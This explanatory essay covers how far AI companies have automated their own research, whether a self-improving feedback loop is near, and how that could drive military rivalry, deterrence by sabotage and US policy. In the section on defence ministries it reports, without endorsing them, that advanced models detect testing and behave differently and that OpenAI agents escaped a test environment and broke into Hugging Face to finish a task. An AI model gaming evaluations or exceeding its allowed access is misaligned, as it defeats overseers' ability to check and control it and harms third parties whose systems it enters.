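In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's newest model fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

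Most of the other figures also come from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research work led by Claude | About 1%, early 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| How often Claude beat people at research decisions | 50%, 2025 models | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic |
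| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents | Near $0, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 | OpenAI |

The spending figures come from a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. He guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, but not how much they discover with them. Similarly, writing 80% of the code doesn't amount to doing 80% of the research, since a model can write thousands of lines for an experiment that wasn't worth running.

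The 26% figure is more relevant because it covers work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI can do 26% of the tasks, research speeds up by at most 1.4 times when it needs tasks in fixed proportions, and by at most a little over two times when tasks are partly interchangeable. These limits don't account for Claude's help with the other 74%.

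Outsiders have run smaller tests. Conitzer, a computer scientist, asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could with the resources available. The system trained a small model from scratch after one short prompt, then made some improvements when he asked. The result was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. His test shows that AI can carry out the steps of training a model, which is much easier than finding a better way to train one.

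METR tested how well AI models could find better training methods, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500, for each further 1% gain. Six AI models started from a recent record with budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%, but made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but the same is true of the methods used at a frontier laboratory.

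### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the whole feedback loop between AI capability and AI research. They use an index of AI capability on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

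They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

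The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity. That makes it more likely that the loop was below the threshold over the period. But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity grew 1.5-fold over the first ten points and reached fourfold over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% per point, above the threshold. In its note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

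Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Sceptics doubt that the trend will continue. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that picks the low apples on a tree. It picks an impressive number at first, but the higher apples stay out of reach until someone builds a taller robot. If this is right, laboratories will see a burst of small improvements and then a slowdown each time they release a better model.

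*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) raises a more theoretical objection. It reviews systems that revise their own answers, instructions or code, and finds that most stop improving after a few rounds and some get worse without outside feedback. It also warns that models trained repeatedly on AI-written text can lose variety and accuracy. These are good reasons to doubt that a model could improve indefinitely by criticising itself, but they apply less to automated AI research, where an agent can run an experiment and measure whether training got faster.

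Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Conitzer notes that some AI companies may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate. He also doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product might do.

Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In a METR survey published in August 2025, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple its pace by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The survey estimates and Clark's could both be reasonable, because a system might do all the research and still only double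 the pace of progress.

Better data would narrow the dispute. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly give some teams more researchers or more computing power and compare the results. They also propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of people. A laboratory could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

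## Self-improving AI and military rivalry

If AI came to do most AI research, the first state to reach that point could have better software within weeks but would wait years for better weapons. Rivals could use that delay to copy the work or to attack.

### From faster research to military power

Military gains would come first in software because it needs no factory. A new model can start searching an enemy's networks for flaws the day it finishes training. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect attackers to have the advantage against power grids and water systems, which may run software that nobody has updated for years. Military networks are harder targets. Many have no internet connection, defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws, and an attack often reveals the flaw it used. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium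 plant, depended on detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, which better coding alone doesn't supply.

Weapons design would follow. AI could propose thousands of missile designs and try them in simulation, but engineers would still have to flight-test the missile and find out the cause of any failure. Suppose a missile takes four years to design, three to test and five to produce in useful numbers. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 12 years to 8.4.

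Production would probably change last, because it needs machine tools, explosives, chips and trained workers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that sceptics stress this delay. One sceptic is the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from the US research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as capable people.

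Enthusiasts reply that AI could design robots to build the factories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But people would have to build the first robot factories in the ordinary way, and a rival could watch the construction by satellite.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that AI will provide one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

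1. The first state to automate AI research will pull further and further ahead.
2. It will turn its lead into new weapons before rivals catch up.
3. Those weapons will defeat the rivals' nuclear deterrents.
4. The state will keep control of its AI.
5. It will therefore be able to dominate every other state.

Whether the leader pulls ahead depends on the returns to research, which remain uncertain. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. But a trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copied them would gain much of that progress at once. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect any lead to be short-lived for this reason.

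*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a lead in AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden jump in military power. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep up through their own projects or interfere before the leader's advantage became decisive.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrents

Aschenbrenner's claim that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" is the hardest to support. A deterrent can work even if very little of it survives, because few leaders would accept losing two or three of their own cities to win.

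Suppose the defender has 100 nuclear missiles, each hidden separately, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying or intercepting each one.

| Chance of stopping each missile | Missiles that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99%, the attacker would probably be hit at least once. In reality, the chances wouldn't be independent. One good type of decoy could save dozens of missiles, while one successful hack of the command network could stop them all. An attacker would therefore look for a weakness that the missiles share.

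Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate every mobile launcher, or run a missile shield. Each of these also needs physical equipment. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 km/h can move up to 20 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to track every launcher continuously and redirect its missiles in flight. Better software can pick a submarine's faint noise out of a recording, but only if there are sensors in that part of the ocean, where an enemy can find and disable them. A defender can counter a missile shield with cheap decoys.

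An attack on the command network looks more plausible, since it might need only software. A state that feared such an attack could keep old, isolated equipment, or let its crews fire if they lost contact with headquarters. Letting crews fire would protect the deterrent but make an unauthorised launch more likely.

According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. They also present the opposite view, that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat gorillas. The comparison is a good reason not to call such disarmament impossible, but it isn't evidence that any particular method would work. The attacker would also face uncertainty, because it could never rehearse the whole strike.

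A large advantage below the nuclear level, such as a cyberweapon that cripples a rival's infrastructure, seems much more likely. But a government might act merely because it fears losing its deterrent.

### How fear could lead to a preventive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do so. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

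A simple model shows when such an attack would seem worthwhile. Let 1 stand for everything that two equally strong states might fight over, so that each expects to hold half. One state sees that the other is ahead in AI. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.5 minus the cost of the war, *c*. If it waits, it keeps 0.5 unless the leader gains total advantage, with probability *q*, in which case it gets nothing. Attack pays if

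0.5 − *c* > 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 2*c*.

Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of total defeat exceeds 60% when the cost is 0.3, or 90% when the cost is 0.45. It is never worthwhile when the cost is 0.5 or more.

This assumes that the attack always removes the threat. If it works with probability *s*, and otherwise leaves the rival's chances unchanged, attacking is worthwhile only if *q* > 2*c*/*s*.

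| Cost of the attack | Attack always works | Works 80% of the time | Works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Pays above 10% | Above 12.5% | Above 20% |
| 0.3 | Above 60% | Above 75% | Never |
| 0.45 | Above 90% | Never | Never |

Both sides would lose far more than 0.5 in an all-out nuclear war, so the danger comes from leaders who believe they can keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman think a state might believe this about a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres.

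War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer a deal. Suppose war costs each side 0.3 and *q* is 70%. Waiting is then worth 0.15 to the state that is behind, and attacking is worth 0.2. The leader would also get only 0.2 from a war, so both would do better if the leader promised to leave its rival 0.4 whatever happened. But once the leader had total advantage, nothing could make it keep the promise. Fearon described this as a commitment problem in a 1995 article on why rational states fight.

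A deal therefore has to take effect before the breakthrough. If inspections cut *q* from 70% to 50%, waiting would be worth 0.25 and attacking would no longer be better than waiting. Without inspections, a government has to guess *q* and may guess badly. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles.

They also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack may not stop a programme, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds quickly. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also raise the stakes in an existing conflict.

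### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his colleagues Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang believe that the same fear could keep the peace. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, whose agents the Pentagon uses in Thunderforge. They argue that a state that wanted to dominate through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, and so might not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think that the great powers are already in this position.

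Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. It then moves to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They want rivals to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They consider underground data centres impractical because these could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

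The threat of sabotage is believable because a state would expect to lose little by carrying it out. If a hack took almost no resources but had a 10% chance of starting a war, and the war meant a loss of 0.45, the expected loss would be 0.045. Assuming the hack worked, it would be worthwhile once *q* exceeded 9%. But such a low threshold also means that a state might sabotage a rival on weak evidence.

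MAIM has many critics. Rendall and colleagues cite several, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. An obvious difficulty is that satellites can detect a missile launch, but not a better training method running on the same chips as before. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a flaw in a phone or an office chat program is enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true today, but companies would probably tighten their security if they knew sabotage was likely.

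A red line is also hard to draw, because research becomes automated gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. No particular share of automated work marks the point at which a rival should act.

The risk of unintended escalation may be the most serious objection. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as useful cover for a saboteur. But a government might blame an innocent rival for an accidental failure and retaliate. Covert sabotage also can't deter a state that never notices it, though it may slow that state down.

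These objections make it doubtful that mutual sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, which relies on visible weapons and a clear line, though they don't show that states will refrain from sabotage.

Other strategists want to make AI projects harder to disable. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's commentary on MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), later helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States needn't rely on winning an all-out race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

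In the model, more resilient data centres lower *s*, the chance that an attack works, and so make attacking less attractive. MAIM relies on a high *s* to deter everyone from racing. Resilience would therefore reassure a leader that feared attack, but it would also remove a restraint on one that wanted to dominate.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage has good reason not to race to build it. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack before its rival finished building the system. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its creator's, so losing control of it would be a disaster. And if the creator kept control, the few people in charge could use the system against their own country's institutions.

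A state has to survive all three dangers to win. With invented figures, an 80% chance of surviving each one would give it a 51% chance of winning (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If winning were worth 1 and each side could keep half of that when both held back, racing would be hardly any better than restraint. At 70% for each danger, the chance of winning would fall to 34%. But a confident government that put each figure at 95% would see an 86% chance of winning and would probably race.

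Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Reliable inspections could therefore be enough to sustain restraint in a trust dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, to a mathematical model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

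Inspections would be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest, because a superintelligence project would not be as easy to distinguish from civilian AI as they expect. Companies currently develop their most advanced models for sale, and can use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do research.

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues identify three risks of an AI race: the United States could lose it, start a war or lose control of the AI. Aschenbrenner argues for racing on the grounds that a country well ahead can give up part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States had secured that lead, and that Washington might not use any of it for safety.

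The second objection has some support. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. In the model, the state that is behind has good reason to fear disarming alone. But Katzke and Futerman propose that both sides hold back and check on each other.

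Cooperation on safety might be possible even without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. The same reasoning applies to methods of controlling AI. But those methods sometimes have military uses too, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better military planner.

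### RAND's "freedom of action" strategy

RAND's 2026 strategy, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, recommends preparing for several futures. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises the seven simpler strategies that RAND compares.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it looks best |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead in AI and suppress rival programmes | One state can gain and keep a decisive advantage |
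| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with others, including China | States can cooperate and verify |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test models and prepare for accidents | People and advanced AI can coexist |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set limits, with verification | States can agree to stop |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Suppression works |
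| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement for safety | Slowing down is the greater danger |

Nobody yet knows which of these conditions will hold. RAND therefore recommends "freedom of action", which means spending now to keep the options open. The government would fund safety research and ways to share AI's benefits, and it would learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad. It would also develop tools to verify agreements, reform its security agencies and prepare the public for crises.

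This is sensible for tools such as verification, which would be useful under several of the strategies. It is less helpful when one option rules out another. A programme to suppress Chinese AI, for example, would make joint development with China much harder, so a president would eventually have to choose between them. Clark thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy now, and compares this to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes.

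### Dangers inside a defence ministry

A race would also push a defence ministry to develop AI in greater secrecy. That would protect the work from spies but leave fewer people able to notice faults. The American defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and leaves out those used solely for research and testing. A secret project to automate AI research could easily fall outside it. Secrecy would also make rivals less certain about the leader's progress, and so more likely to fear that the leader was far ahead.

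Pressure to skip tests would increase as the race became closer. If safety tests took four months, a ministry that believed it was a year ahead could finish them and keep its lead, but one that believed it was two months ahead could not. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. Hegseth's trade-off may be reasonable for a tool that summarises supply reports, because staff can correct its mistakes. It is much riskier for a system that designs its own successor, because the system could pass its faults on to the successor.

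Rendall and colleagues report that advanced models can often detect testing and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model that stayed within its limits in every trial might therefore still exceed them in use.

Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop the system. Hendrycks and colleagues call this highly likely if states automate AI research at full speed with today's safeguards. This is a judgement because, as they acknowledge, nobody can safely run large-scale tests of the later stages. They note that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more.

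Some officials share the concern. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of respondents put the chance of losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of those surveyed had served in the Defense Department. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal's warning that a runaway AI could do damage anywhere, including in the Pentagon. It also describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The agents did this to complete an assigned task, not to gain power, but a defence ministry's agents might have access to much more dangerous systems.

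A small group could also seize power with an AI that obeyed it perfectly, because the group would no longer need many officers and soldiers to cooperate. A government could reduce this danger by requiring several independent offices to approve any major change to the system, and by giving Congress and the courts access to its records. NSPM-11's policy that no supplier should be able to disable a military AI system removes one outside check, but it also prevents a company's managers from using that ability to pressure the government.

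### What is known about China

Arguments that the United States should race often assume that China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign of this. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". However, Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's main objective. That is a commercial goal rather than a state programme, but a secret state programme might leave few public traces.

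Claims that China is building self-improving weapons need even more care. Rendall and colleagues cite no Chinese plan, budget or contract for such weapons, but they weren't investigating weapons programmes, so this doesn't disprove the claims. The term "self-improving" can also mislead, since it might refer only to drones that an army retrains on new footage.

### What governments have done

The American defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed it as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a bill (U.S. Congress, 2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services.

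AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the committee's duties. It has to:

- write a policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI
- forecast which technologies might lead to AGI
- assess what adversaries are doing and how to defend against it
- work out how commanders could keep oversight of advanced AI and override it.

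The override could be technical or a matter of policy, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The law doesn't mention recursive self-improvement by name, but the forecasts would almost certainly have to cover it.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version of the unclassified part. The committee closes at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that it existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the committee may have been meeting privately. If it began on time and met only as often as the law requires, it would have about four meetings before the report was due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth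 for a briefing in March, and Basumallik and colleagues think such attention could stop busy officials from treating the report as a formality.

In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would give the Pentagon's AI chief a duty to prepare for AGI. As drafted, that duty would continue after the steering committee ends.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Given how Washington now uses "super intelligence", the American name doesn't show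 that the two sides plan to discuss AI far more capable than people.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Vinh Nguyen includes the dialogue among his priorities for the new White House AI task force. The incident channel could be useful fairly soon. If a Chinese training run failed, or an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, officials could ask whether it was deliberate before retaliating. They would still have to decide whether to believe the answer, and a telephone line wouldn't let either side inspect the other's data centres.
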